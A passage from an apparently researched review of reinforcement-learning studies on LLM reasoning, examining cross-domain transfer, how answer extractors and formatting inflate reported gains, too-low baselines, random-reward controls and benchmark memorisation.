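| Mathematics problems | 21.5% | 29.7% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 21.1% | 29.4% | 21.4% | 24.3% |
| Code | 31.2% | 32.1% | 13.9% | 17.6% |

On zebra puzzles, the pretrained version gained 21 points from training on mathematics and 31 from training on code, while the Instruct version's score barely changed. None of these three kinds of training took the pretrained version past 31.5%, the Instruct version's score without any RL. A study that used only the pretrained version would therefore report impressive transfer from mathematics to logic that it would not have found with the Instruct version.

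The result differs on knights and knaves, where the Instruct version gained 15 points from training on mathematics, more than the pretrained version did. A lack of instruction tuning can't explain that gain, but the prompt might. Li and colleagues tested their models with the template used in RL training, which requires the reasoning and answer to be placed between special tags. The starting models had not been trained with this template.

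Another of their tests shows how much a template can matter. They trained the Instruct version on knights and knaves and then tested it with three templates. On MATH-500 it scored 73.2% with the training template and 1.8% with the template normally used for Qwen models. The same model was tested each time, so the gap can't be due to a difference in its knowledge of mathematics.

### Domains that improve under almost any training

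The choice of held-out domain matters as much as the choice of starting model. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a training set called Guru that covers mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Simulation here means predicting a program's output or input without running it. They started from the pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and trained them on one domain at a time, using 3,000 examples from each domain.

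Scores in mathematics, code and science rose under most kinds of training, but scores in logic, simulation and tables hardly rose unless the model had trained on the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost anything could bring out those abilities. Pretraining included far fewer logic grids, so the models had to learn that skill during RL. If they are right, an improvement in mathematics after training on tables is elicitation and shows little about what the model learned from tables.

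Differences in difficulty could also explain part of this pattern. Within mathematics, scores rose much more on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2024. Scores barely changed on the tests where they started lowest, including the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. A test that is far too hard for a model will show no transfer even if the model has become somewhat better at reasoning. The researchers also chose which checkpoint to report by its average score over all the tests, including the held-out ones, which tends to exaggerate the gains that did appear.

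Answer format could hide transfer to logic as well. In a separate comparison, Cheng and colleagues tested five models that other groups had trained on mathematics or science. None scored above 1.2% on zebra puzzles. Partly correct solutions earn partial credit, so even a grid filled in at random should score higher than that. The models probably failed to produce a grid that the marking program could read. Guru's 7B model, which had trained on such puzzles, scored 39.4%, but some unknown part of its lead must come from format.

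*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar asymmetry with a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using 5,000 training problems from each of four domains: mathematics, science, knights and knaves, and a collection of 36 other puzzle types. Training on any of the four raised the MATH-500 score by 18 to 26 points. On knights and knaves, training on that type of puzzle raised the score from 21% to 98%, while training on any of the other three domains raised it only to between 26% and 33%.

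The size of the gains in mathematics and science is doubtful, though, because another laboratory measured much higher scores for the same starting model. Yang and colleagues put its starting accuracy at 36% to 42% on MATH-500 and 8% to 11% on GPQA, where questions have four options and guessing gives 25%. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6% on MATH-500 and 43.4% on GPQA-Diamond. In Yang and colleagues' first comparison, the model reached only 66.3% on MATH-500 after training on mathematics, which is lower than Yin and colleagues' score for the starting model. Its GPQA score after that training was 19.6%, a reported gain of nine points but still below chance.

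Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, with a program checking the answers. Its score on GPQA-Diamond was 43.4% both before and after training. The gain in science did not appear in this model, which started well above guessing. However, the test has only 198 questions, so chance could hide a real change of a few points.

They designed the experiment mainly to separate the effects of the training prompts and the reward method, which usually change together. They trained on 5,000 prompts at a time, taken from competition mathematics, general questions in many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a check of the final answer or a reward model that never saw the correct answer.

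The choice of training domain and reward made little difference to scores on mathematics and code. Training on mathematics with checked answers raised MATH-500 to 79.8% and HumanEval from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training on chat with the reward model raised them to 79.2% and 82.3%. Because chat training had practically the same effect on HumanEval, the 24-point gain after mathematics training is not evidence that anything specific to mathematics transferred to code.

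The model did solve more problems after mathematics training, so the gains were not only a matter of format. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH-500 and found that correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer accounted for only 1.8% of the starting model's responses. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after the training. But the experiment makes it doubtful that the model needed mathematics to improve in this way, since training on chat responses scored by a reward model was enough. Chat training is not a completely unrelated control, though, because some chat requests involve reasoning and a good reward model probably gives higher scores to correct and well-reasoned answers.

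The choice of reward mattered much more for conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses to open-ended requests, the win rate rose from 4.3% before training to 29.9% after training on mathematics with checked answers, and to 61.2% after training on chat scored by the reward model. So even mathematics training improved conversation considerably, as measured by the judge model's comparisons, though the starting model was again a pretrained one that had not been trained for conversation.

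### When mathematics training seems to harm code

Li and colleagues report that training on mathematics improves performance on puzzles but worsens it on code. The other experiments don't support the claim about code. The table gives scores before and after training on mathematics problems.

| Study | Starting model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.2% → 68.9% | 47.4% → 51.4% |
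| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.4% → 53.0% | 56.1% → 39.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 70.1% → 82.0% | 64.8% → 39.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.9% → 78.1% | 62.8% → 53.6% |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 58.5% → 82.9% | 44.1% → 61.1% |

HumanEval and MBPP both test the writing of short Python functions, so a real change in programming skill should move both scores in the same direction. In two of the five rows, the scores move in opposite directions, with gains of up to 12 points and losses of up to 26. Across the studies, the change on MBPP ranges from −26 to +17 points.

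The choice of template may explain some apparent losses on coding tests. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.8% on MBPP. After training on knights and knaves, it scored 51.8% with the training template but 64.4% with the usual Qwen template, so changing the template removed almost all of the 13-point loss. Li and colleagues didn't repeat this check for the models trained on mathematics, but the same thing could well have happened there. A loss on a coding test is therefore weak evidence of lost programming skill unless it persists when the template is changed.

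The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on a broad mix of mathematics problems and another mainly on harder ones. The model trained on harder problems did better in mathematics, scoring 21.7% rather than 15.8% on AIME 2024, for example, but it did worse on the coding benchmark HumanEval, scoring 73.1% rather than 82.3%. Two laboratories that both trained on mathematics could therefore find opposite effects on code because they filtered their problems differently.

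The effect of training on one domain can also depend on what the model was trained on just before. Yang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and then science, and another on science and then mathematics. The first model scored 83.3% on MATH-500 and 40.8% on GPQA, a science test, while the second scored 77.8% and 25.4%. The second model's GPQA score is almost exactly what guessing would give, although training on science alone had brought it to 38.3%. The model may have forgotten some science. It may also have learned from the mathematics problems to answer with a number or an expression, when GPQA requires a letter. The scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

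### Training on the test itself

Benchmarks such as MATH and GSM8K come in two parts, a training split for practice and a test split for the exam. Normally, a model that has practised on the exam questions should have a large and unfair advantage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how large it is. They trained one copy of a model on the training split and another directly on the test split, tested both on the test split, and computed what they call the Oracle Performance Gap:

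gap = (score after training on the test split − score after training on the training split) / score after training on the test split

For RL, the gap between training on the training split and training on the test questions was close to zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.8% on MATH before training, 74.04% after RL on the training split and 74.00% after RL on the test questions. On GSM8K, the corresponding scores after RL were 91.7% and 91.9%. The gaps were similarly small with a Llama model, with another RL algorithm, and on tests of medicine and logic. For SFT, the gap was much larger, about 35% on MATH.

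Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen questions no longer shows that an RL model generalises. This is slightly too strong, because RL training provides no worked solutions, only feedback on whether the model's own attempts were right. A few passes through the test questions may therefore not be enough for the model to memorise them, in which case training on them is less of an unfair advantage than it sounds. The starting model's pretraining data might also have included both splits. The researchers reply that RL still improved on the starting model, but RL may only have improved its recall of that data.

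The result fits with the other experiments. Within a study, training on chat requests, puzzles or the test questions themselves can raise a mathematics score by roughly similar amounts, so the score alone isn't enough to tell what the model learned. The amount of data doesn't seem to matter much either. On HeadQA, the 7B model scored 72.9% after RL on a tenth of the training split and 75.2% after RL on all of it. The paper gives the score before training as 52.2%, but this may be a copying error, because the untrained models' HeadQA scores match those of the models after SFT on the test to two decimal places.

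Chen and colleagues also tested where the gains stop. They trained on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training data than the one before. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the nearest set, 5 points on the middle one and 1.25 on the fourth, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. That loss is equivalent to only two questions out of 80, so it is weak evidence of harm. The steady decline across the sets is more convincing, and the 3B model showed it too. It suggests that some of what a model learns from RL is specific to the kind of problem it trained on, even when this doesn't show in a benchmark average.

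### Which held-out domains are informative

MATH-500, GSM8K and HumanEval are poor tests of transfer for the pretrained Qwen models that most of these studies use. Higher scores on them may show that training helped, but not what the model learned. GPQA is more useful if the starting model scores clearly above 25%, as it did in the studies by Huan and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues. One of these studies found a 15-point gain on GPQA after training on mathematics and the other found none, so the evidence for transfer to science is mixed.

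LegalBench has the opposite weakness. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with a single training domain, its score never changed by more than half a point, even after training on knowledge questions. Perhaps nothing transferred to law, or perhaps the test is insensitive to this kind of training. Distinguishing the two would require training a model on the same kind of legal questions and checking whether the score rises.

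Knights and knaves is the best of these tests. A random answer is almost never right, since a puzzle with eight people has 256 possible answers. Training on the puzzles themselves raises models' scores to between 94% and 99%, so the test can detect learning. Unrelated training has a small effect. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, science training added less than four points and mathematics training added nine. Mathematics training added nine and 15 points in Li and colleagues' two runs. The gains from mathematics are about an eighth to a sixth of those from training on the puzzles. They are probably the best sign of transfer in any of these experiments, though the unfamiliar template may have lowered the scores of Li and colleagues' starting models. Mathematics and the puzzles are also similar, since both require exact, step-by-step reasoning.

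Simulation and table questions could serve the same purpose if the starting model can already answer in the required form. Program-generated puzzles, such as those in the software library Reasoning Gym, also let researchers set the difficulty so that a model's starting score is not close to zero or the maximum. Law, medicine and finance are further from mathematics, so gains there would be stronger evidence of general reasoning. But the usual tests in these fields depend heavily on knowledge, and many are multiple-choice, so a modest improvement in planning could easily go unnoticed.

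## Scoring the same answers with a different extractor

Scores below chance suggest that the extractor often missed a model's answers, but they don't show how much of a particular gain comes from this. An evaluator who kept the responses can measure this by scoring them again with a different extractor. The responses stay the same, so any change in the gain comes from the extractor. In October 2026, Lyu did this for seven released RL models and their starting models.

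### Marking stored responses twice

Each of the seven RL models was trained directly from a public starting model, with no SFT in between. Lyu had all the models answer up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks and stored their responses. Lyu then scored the responses with extractors copied from public evaluation and training code, and again with a single "fixed extractor" written for the study. For multiple-choice questions, the fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", on a line of its own, or after "option" or "choice". Any response with none of these counts as wrong.

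This gives two gains for the same responses, a reported gain from a public extractor and a fixed-extractor gain. The difference between them measures the format gain:

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

One of the benchmarks is ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Asked for a runner's average speed, the starting model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The RL model trained from it put the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the starting model wrong. Over 500 questions, such an extractor gives a reported gain of 30.6 points, while the fixed extractor gives 9.8. The format gain is 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

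Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the starting model's responses, compared with 7 of the RL model's. The extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math repository, which also looks for letters in the running text, found the correct answer in 43 of those 56. With that extractor, the gain almost disappeared:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain on ARC-Challenge (points) |
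|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | box or explicitly stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Neither of Lyu's prompts asked for the "Answer:" line that simple-evals needs, so the simple-evals result is weak evidence about the models. But even without the simple-evals extractors, the highest and lowest gains from the public extractors differed by a median of 10 points across all combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt. With them, the median was 15 points.

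### The result for four pairs of 7B models

Lyu's main result covers three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the training domain: ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The last two test knowledge of many subjects. The format share is a fraction of the reported gain, so Lyu kept only comparisons where that gain was clearly positive. Lyu also required the fixed extractor to find an answer in at least half of each model's responses, at similar rates for the two models. This left 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7B models. Their average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed one. The format share pooled over all 46 comparisons was 82%.

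The RL models boxed their answers more often than the starting models, which usually gave the answer in a sentence. Among the out-of-domain multiple-choice responses that the fixed extractor could read, 58% of the RL models' responses contained a box, compared with 27% of the starting models'. Responses cut off by the token limit don't explain this difference, because it was larger (82% against 35%) on questions where neither model reached the limit.

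On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed nearly all their answers, and the extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain. A change in format could therefore greatly inflate these models' gains outside mathematics while barely affecting their gains in mathematics, and this pattern would look exactly like transfer.

Keeping only comparisons with large reported gains probably raised the share somewhat, because the reported gain includes the format gain, and the selection therefore favours cases with a large format gain. When Lyu pooled every readable comparison with a reported gain or loss, the share was 75%.

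Lyu also used language models to check the fixed extractor. Two models each read 2,720 of the responses, without seeing the correct answers or which model wrote each response, and a third settled their disagreements. By their reading, 77% of the reported gain was format gain, but the sample was too small to tell whether this differs from 82%. All three were versions of Claude, so they may share some mistakes, and no person has checked the responses.

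### How far the result applies

All four pairs come from the SimpleRL family of releases, and the three pairs based on Qwen models account for nearly all of the reported gain. The result also depends heavily on using extractors that check for a boxed answer first. The format share was 85% and 83% for the two extractors that read only boxed answers, but 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, each measured on its own set of comparisons. Lyu chose to use the box-first extractors on these three benchmarks, which the extractors' own repositories mostly don't do.

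Lyu also chose the prompts. The format share was 79% with the prompt that asked for the answer in a box and 86% with the one that did not. In an earlier pilot, Lyu tested one of the Qwen pairs on MMLU with a third prompt, which replaced the model's default system message. The format share was 31%, compared with 88% and 86% for the same pair on MMLU with the two main prompts.

The largest exception is Qwen2.5-32B trained with the DAPO algorithm. Its format share was about 2%, with a 95% interval from −19% to 20%, so nearly all of the reported gain remained under the fixed extractor. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the starting model already gave one in 99% of its responses, so RL had little room to change the format. Without that request, the RL model boxed its answer in only 15% of responses. Before running this test, Lyu had said that a share below 40% would limit the main result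 to models of 7B and below. But this pair also differs from the others in developer and training method, so size may not explain the low share.

A fixed extractor can also make RL appear to lower accuracy. In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, the RL model scored 19 points lower than its starting model, but the extractor could extract an answer from only 53% of the RL model's responses, compared with 80% of the starting model's. Among responses with an extracted answer, the RL model was slightly more accurate. The apparent loss was also due to a change in format, because training had moved the model's answers away from the places the extractor checks.

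Lyu did not decompose any published gain. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper used its own prompt and sampling settings, which Lyu did not reproduce, so the 82% can't be applied to its figures. Lyu also looked at how 18 recent releases produced their results on multiple-choice tests outside the training domain. At least 13 of the 17 results came from extracting answers from generated text, so they may include format gains, but nobody has measured the size of those gains.

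### Starting scores that were too low

Published papers rarely include the responses needed for such a test, but readers can compare their starting scores with other measurements of the same model. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) makes this comparison for seven widely read RL papers. In most of them, the starting score was lower than the official score or one from a standardised evaluation. In several, the RL model's final score was lower than what others had measured for the starting model.

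Their main example is the paper *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which reported a MATH-500 score of 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%, and two other papers reported 64.8% and 63.6%. In *Spurious Rewards*, training with correct rewards added 28.8 points, for a final score of about 78%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain is about 14 points, roughly half as large. A reward for format alone added 16.4 points, which raised the score to about 65%, close to what the other groups had measured before any training.

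A summary of the essay by Baobao Algorithm Notes, *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, describes two similar cases. One paper rewarded a model for being confident in its own answers and tested it on GSM8K in a format the starting model could not follow. With the usual boxed format, the starting model scored higher than the paper's RL model. In the other, a model trained without external reward did not beat its starting model's official score.

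Some of these official scores came from prompts that included a few worked examples, while the RL models answered without any. Chandak and colleagues admit that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but they argue that if RL improves reasoning, it should at least do better than adding examples to a prompt, which requires no training.

A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page raised the more serious objection that Chandak and colleagues had not retested the RL models. A better evaluation might have raised the scores before and after RL by 15 points each and left the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing both models would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released with the papers.

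Lyu's stored responses show that changing the extractor can affect a starting model and its RL-trained version very differently. They include responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in the *Spurious Rewards* example, and from the SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it. On MMLU, switching from a box-only extractor to the fixed one raised the starting model's score from 24.0% to 53.6%, but the RL model's only from 55.8% to 57.4%. The measured gain from RL fell from 31.8 points to 3.8, almost entirely because the starting model's score rose. The same may not have happened in the seven papers, whose tests were mostly in mathematics, but an equal increase for both models is a poor default assumption.

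### Strict and lenient scoring

Researchers who train their own models can measure both a strict and a lenient score during the experiment. The strict score counts an answer only if it is correct and in the required format. The lenient score also accepts correct answers written elsewhere in the response. Two studies from September 2026 report both scores.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward that required the answer to be in a box or between tags. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained several models to put the answer after four hash signs and others to put it in a box. The table shows changes in points.

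| Study | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | GSM8K | +23 | +5 |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | +13 | +3 |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | GSM8K | +14 | +8 |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | GSM8K | +64.3 | +4.6 |
| Chang and colleagues | SmolLM2-1.7B | GSM8K | GSM8K | +31.3 | +5.2 |
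| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | +8.5 | −8.7 |

(All are instruction-tuned models. The last row is an average over three training runs with the hash marker, and its lenient score comes from Math-Verify, a program that searches the whole response.)

If the gap is the lenient score minus the strict score, then

strict gain = lenient gain + (gap before training − gap after training)

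In the fourth row, the strict score rose from 11.1% to 75.4%. The lenient score was already about 71% before training, so closing the gap between the two scores accounts for 59.7 points of the 64.3-point gain. Rewording the prompt alone raised the starting model's strict score to 54.4%.

This equation alone doesn't show what caused the gain, so Chang and colleagues also changed the reward. When they rewarded correct answers without requiring the marker, the average strict gain fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. Most of the original gain therefore came from rewarding the marker.

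Lenient scores can also be wrong, because Chang and colleagues' lenient extractor takes the last number in a response when it finds no marker, and that number may not be the model's answer. They therefore asked two people to read 625 responses and decide which answer, if any, each one gave as final. For the model in the fourth row, the estimated gain in correct answers was between 2 and 5 points, close to the lenient gain. With so few responses, however, the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30. The readings can't show that the answers improved, but they do show that the strict score overstated the improvement by at least 34 points.

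The last row matters most for transfer, because the result depends on the requested format. When the prompt asked for the hash marker, the models trained on GSM8K improved on MATH-500 under strict scoring but got worse under lenient scoring. When it asked for a boxed answer, both scores changed by less than two points in every run. An evaluator could therefore report positive, negative or no transfer with the same models and questions.

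One cause was that the value after the marker sometimes differed from the value the model had worked out. In one of the three runs, 67 of the 500 responses had the correct answer in a box but a wrong one after the marker. One response had −50 in the box and 50 after the marker. GSM8K answers are plain numbers, so the model may have learned to write a plain number after the marker whatever the question.

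Training on one answer format can also hide a model's abilities on tests that require another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B used the hash marker in 95% of its GSM8K responses when asked to. After training with boxed answers, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs. When prompted to use the marker on MATH-500, one of these models lost 10.4 points under strict scoring but gained 0.8 under lenient scoring. The same effect could explain some of the losses that earlier studies found in other domains.

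Du and colleagues' results suggest that RL improves formatting early and answers later. They restarted one run after its score had levelled off and trained for another 2,000 steps. The final strict score was 36 points above the starting model's, and the lenient score was 11 points above. Formatting may therefore account for a larger share of the gains in a short training run than in a longer one.

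They also produced the early gain without any training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to find the features that RL had strengthened most. These mostly responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and mathematical markup. Adding them to the starting model's activity raised its strict score from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the RL model after the short run. The lenient score rose much less, from 27.5% to 33.3%. The gain from short training can therefore come from abilities the model already had.

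Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect on easy problems. In another comparison by Du and colleagues, worked examples raised a starting model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, and RL raised it to 76.0%. On MATH-500, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. The 16-point difference between RL and the examples on MATH-500 is harder to explain by format, since the examples also show the model how to present an answer.

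### Using supervised training as a control

Another way to separate format from the rest is to teach the format by SFT first, test the model, and only then apply RLVR. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, did this with Qwen3-4B, although their main aim was to teach it to disprove false mathematical statements. They took true theorems, removed one condition from each, and kept those that became false. The model had to give a counterexample, written as a short Python expression that a program could check. It first imitated 1,000 examples and then trained by RLVR on about 3,500 other statements. The researchers tested it on ordinary mathematics with the same prompt at each stage:

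| Benchmark | Before training | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83% | 82% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | 13% | 55% | 65% |
| MMLU college mathematics | 34% | 54% | 72% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 7% | 8% |

Of the 52 points gained on MATH-500, 42 came from SFT, before any reinforcement learning. Without the middle column, the whole gain would look like transfer from disproving theorems to solving problems. Imitating 1,000 counterexamples is very unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics, especially as its GSM8K score didn't improve. Zouak and colleagues explain that the starting model scored 13% largely because it did not follow the answer template, and that SFT fixed this.

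The remaining 10 points don't necessarily reflect better reasoning. In the counterexample task, the program could evaluate 82% of the answers after SFT and about 95% after RLVR, so the model was still learning to write answers the program could read. RLVR also lasted much longer than SFT and used more problems. A second SFT run as long as the RLVR run would have been a better control. Even after all its training, the model scored lower on MATH-500 than the 71.6% that Yin and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained.

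The GSM8K result is smaller but more convincing. The starting model already answered most GSM8K questions in a readable form, SFT made no difference, and RLVR then added about six points, averaged over four training runs that varied by only one to three points. This is reasonable evidence that practice in finding counterexamples helped with school mathematics, though both tasks are mathematical, so this is near transfer.

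SFT can also harm the model, so it is an imperfect control. Zouak and colleagues gave the model 347 true theorems, using the same prompt as in training, and counted how often it recognised that no counterexample exists. It did so for 27% of them before training, 0% after SFT and 65% after RLVR. If SFT harms a skill that RLVR then repairs, comparing RLVR with SFT overstates how much RLVR improved on the starting model.

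Lenient scoring gave badly misleading results on the same test. When the study's original extractor found no proper answer, it searched the whole response for the word "true" or "false". The starting model often ran out of tokens mid-reasoning, and the extractor then took whichever word came last as the model's answer. The starting model scored 86% this way, compared with 27% under the strict extractor. As a result, RLVR appeared to lower the score by 17 points, whereas the strict extractor showed a gain of 38.

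### When stating an answer is an improvement

A response that never reaches an answer is different from one that puts the answer in an unexpected place. In the ARC-Challenge example, the starting model had answered the question, but the extractor missed it. A model that is still calculating when it reaches the token limit gives its user nothing to use. Learning to finish with an answer makes the model more useful, and stopping at the right point may be part of reasoning well.

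In Lyu's pilot, where the format share was only 31%, most of the remaining gain came from giving readable answers more often. The starting model gave a readable answer in 54.8% of its responses and the RL model in 75.8%. Those answers were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives scores of 30.6% and 43.0%, a gain of 12.4 points. If accuracy had stayed at 55.8%, the gain would still have been 11.7 points.

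MMLU questions have four options, so guessing on another 21% of the questions would have added only about five points. The RL model must have done more than guess on many of its additional answers. But the starting model might have answered the same questions if it had been given a clearer instruction or a higher token limit than the pilot's 1,024. In that case, RL would have brought out an existing ability without improving the model's knowledge or planning.

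On other tests, a higher rate of answering means much less. Zouak and colleagues asked directly whether each of the 347 theorems was true, and all of them were. The starting model gave no verdict on 62% of the theorems and was right on about 93% of the rest, for a score of 36%. After RLVR, the model called 84% of the theorems true. This increase may not reflect better judgment, because a model that had simply learned to answer "true" each time would have scored 100%.

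## Random rewards and tests for memorised questions

Better scoring removes gains that come from formatting, but it can't show whether the remaining gain came from learning which answers were right. Researchers can check this by repeating the training with rewards unrelated to correctness. If the score still rises, the model didn't need correct feedback to improve, so the training must have helped the model use something it already had, which could be a helpful habit or a memory of the test questions.

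### Rewards unrelated to correctness

The control comes from *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained for mathematics, several times with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. One run rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded any response containing a boxed expression. A third used only problems where the starting model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. In the random-reward run, each response earned 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. The table shows the gains in points.

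| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| A common wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Anything in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

(The version of the paper that Chandak and colleagues checked had slightly different figures, such as 16.4 points for the box.)

On MATH-500, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the AIME 2025 score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

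Other groups measured the same starting model at 64% on MATH-500, and from that baseline the random-reward gain is only about seven points. Changing the prompt had a similar effect to training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. A companion blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a gain of 19.4 points from an irrelevant prompt. The prompt can't have taught the model mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the additional problems.

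The researchers also trained eight other models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random, wrong-answer and box rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers. A method tested only on Qwen models may therefore seem to work when almost any reward would have raised the scores. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including runs with uninformative rewards as controls. ScaleLogic, which uses generated logic problems, includes a run with random rewards.

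### How a random reward can change a model

A random reward still changes the model's weights, because GRPO pushes the model towards the responses that receive it and away from the others. Over many problems these pushes should cancel out, because correct and incorrect responses are equally likely to be rewarded. Even if most of the rewarded responses are correct, this doesn't improve the model, because most of the penalised ones are then correct too.

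Shao and colleagues suggest that the pushes fail to cancel because of clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. For each token, the algorithm computes

ratio = the token's probability now / its probability when the model wrote the response

objective = min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token from a rewarded response gets no further push upwards once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token from a penalised response gets no further push downwards once its ratio falls below 0.8. Random pushes cancel on average between the limits, but beyond a limit only the pushes back towards the range remain.

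This favours tokens that were already likely. The limit on increases takes effect at 0.024 for a token that started with a probability of 0.02, but at 1.02 for one that started at 0.85. Since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never restrains the second token's rise. The model therefore tends to do more of what it already did most often. If its usual way of solving problems is also its most accurate, its score improves.

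Shao and colleagues found that random rewards with clipping raised the MATH-500 score by about 21 points. Without clipping, the score did not reliably improve in 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. With the same model and random rewards, their runs without clipping often improved, and their runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This doesn't settle the question, because the ordinary part averages out to zero under random rewards, so the smaller correction can still have more effect if it consistently pushes in one direction. The runs without clipping are better evidence, and they show that clipping isn't necessary for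 a gain.

Their own explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. For a group of G responses of which c are correct, they calculate the expected loss as

loss = c(G − c) / G

This is the reward, relative to the group's mean, that correct responses lose when rewards are random. With 16 responses, it is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. It equals the full amount that correct responses would have received under correct rewards, so random rewards give them no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula may explain why strong models suffer less, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

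In most settings, random rewards probably teach a model nothing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty rewards. In the theory they summarise, the strength of the learning signal is 1 minus the share of wrong answers that earn a reward, minus the share of correct answers that earn none. With coin-flip rewards, both shares are one half, so the signal is zero. They also list two experiments, one in mathematics and one in code, in which models learned nothing from such rewards.

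### Completing a question from its beginning

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen MATH-500 during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first part of each question. They checked whether a model could write the rest of the question word for word, and whether its continuation contained the right answer.

In one example, the prompt was the start of a question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then worked through it and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question about divisors. The example's opening words could be completed in a great many ways, so the original question was almost certainly in Qwen2.5-7B's training data.

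This table shows how often each model completed the question exactly when given the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than the models, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%.

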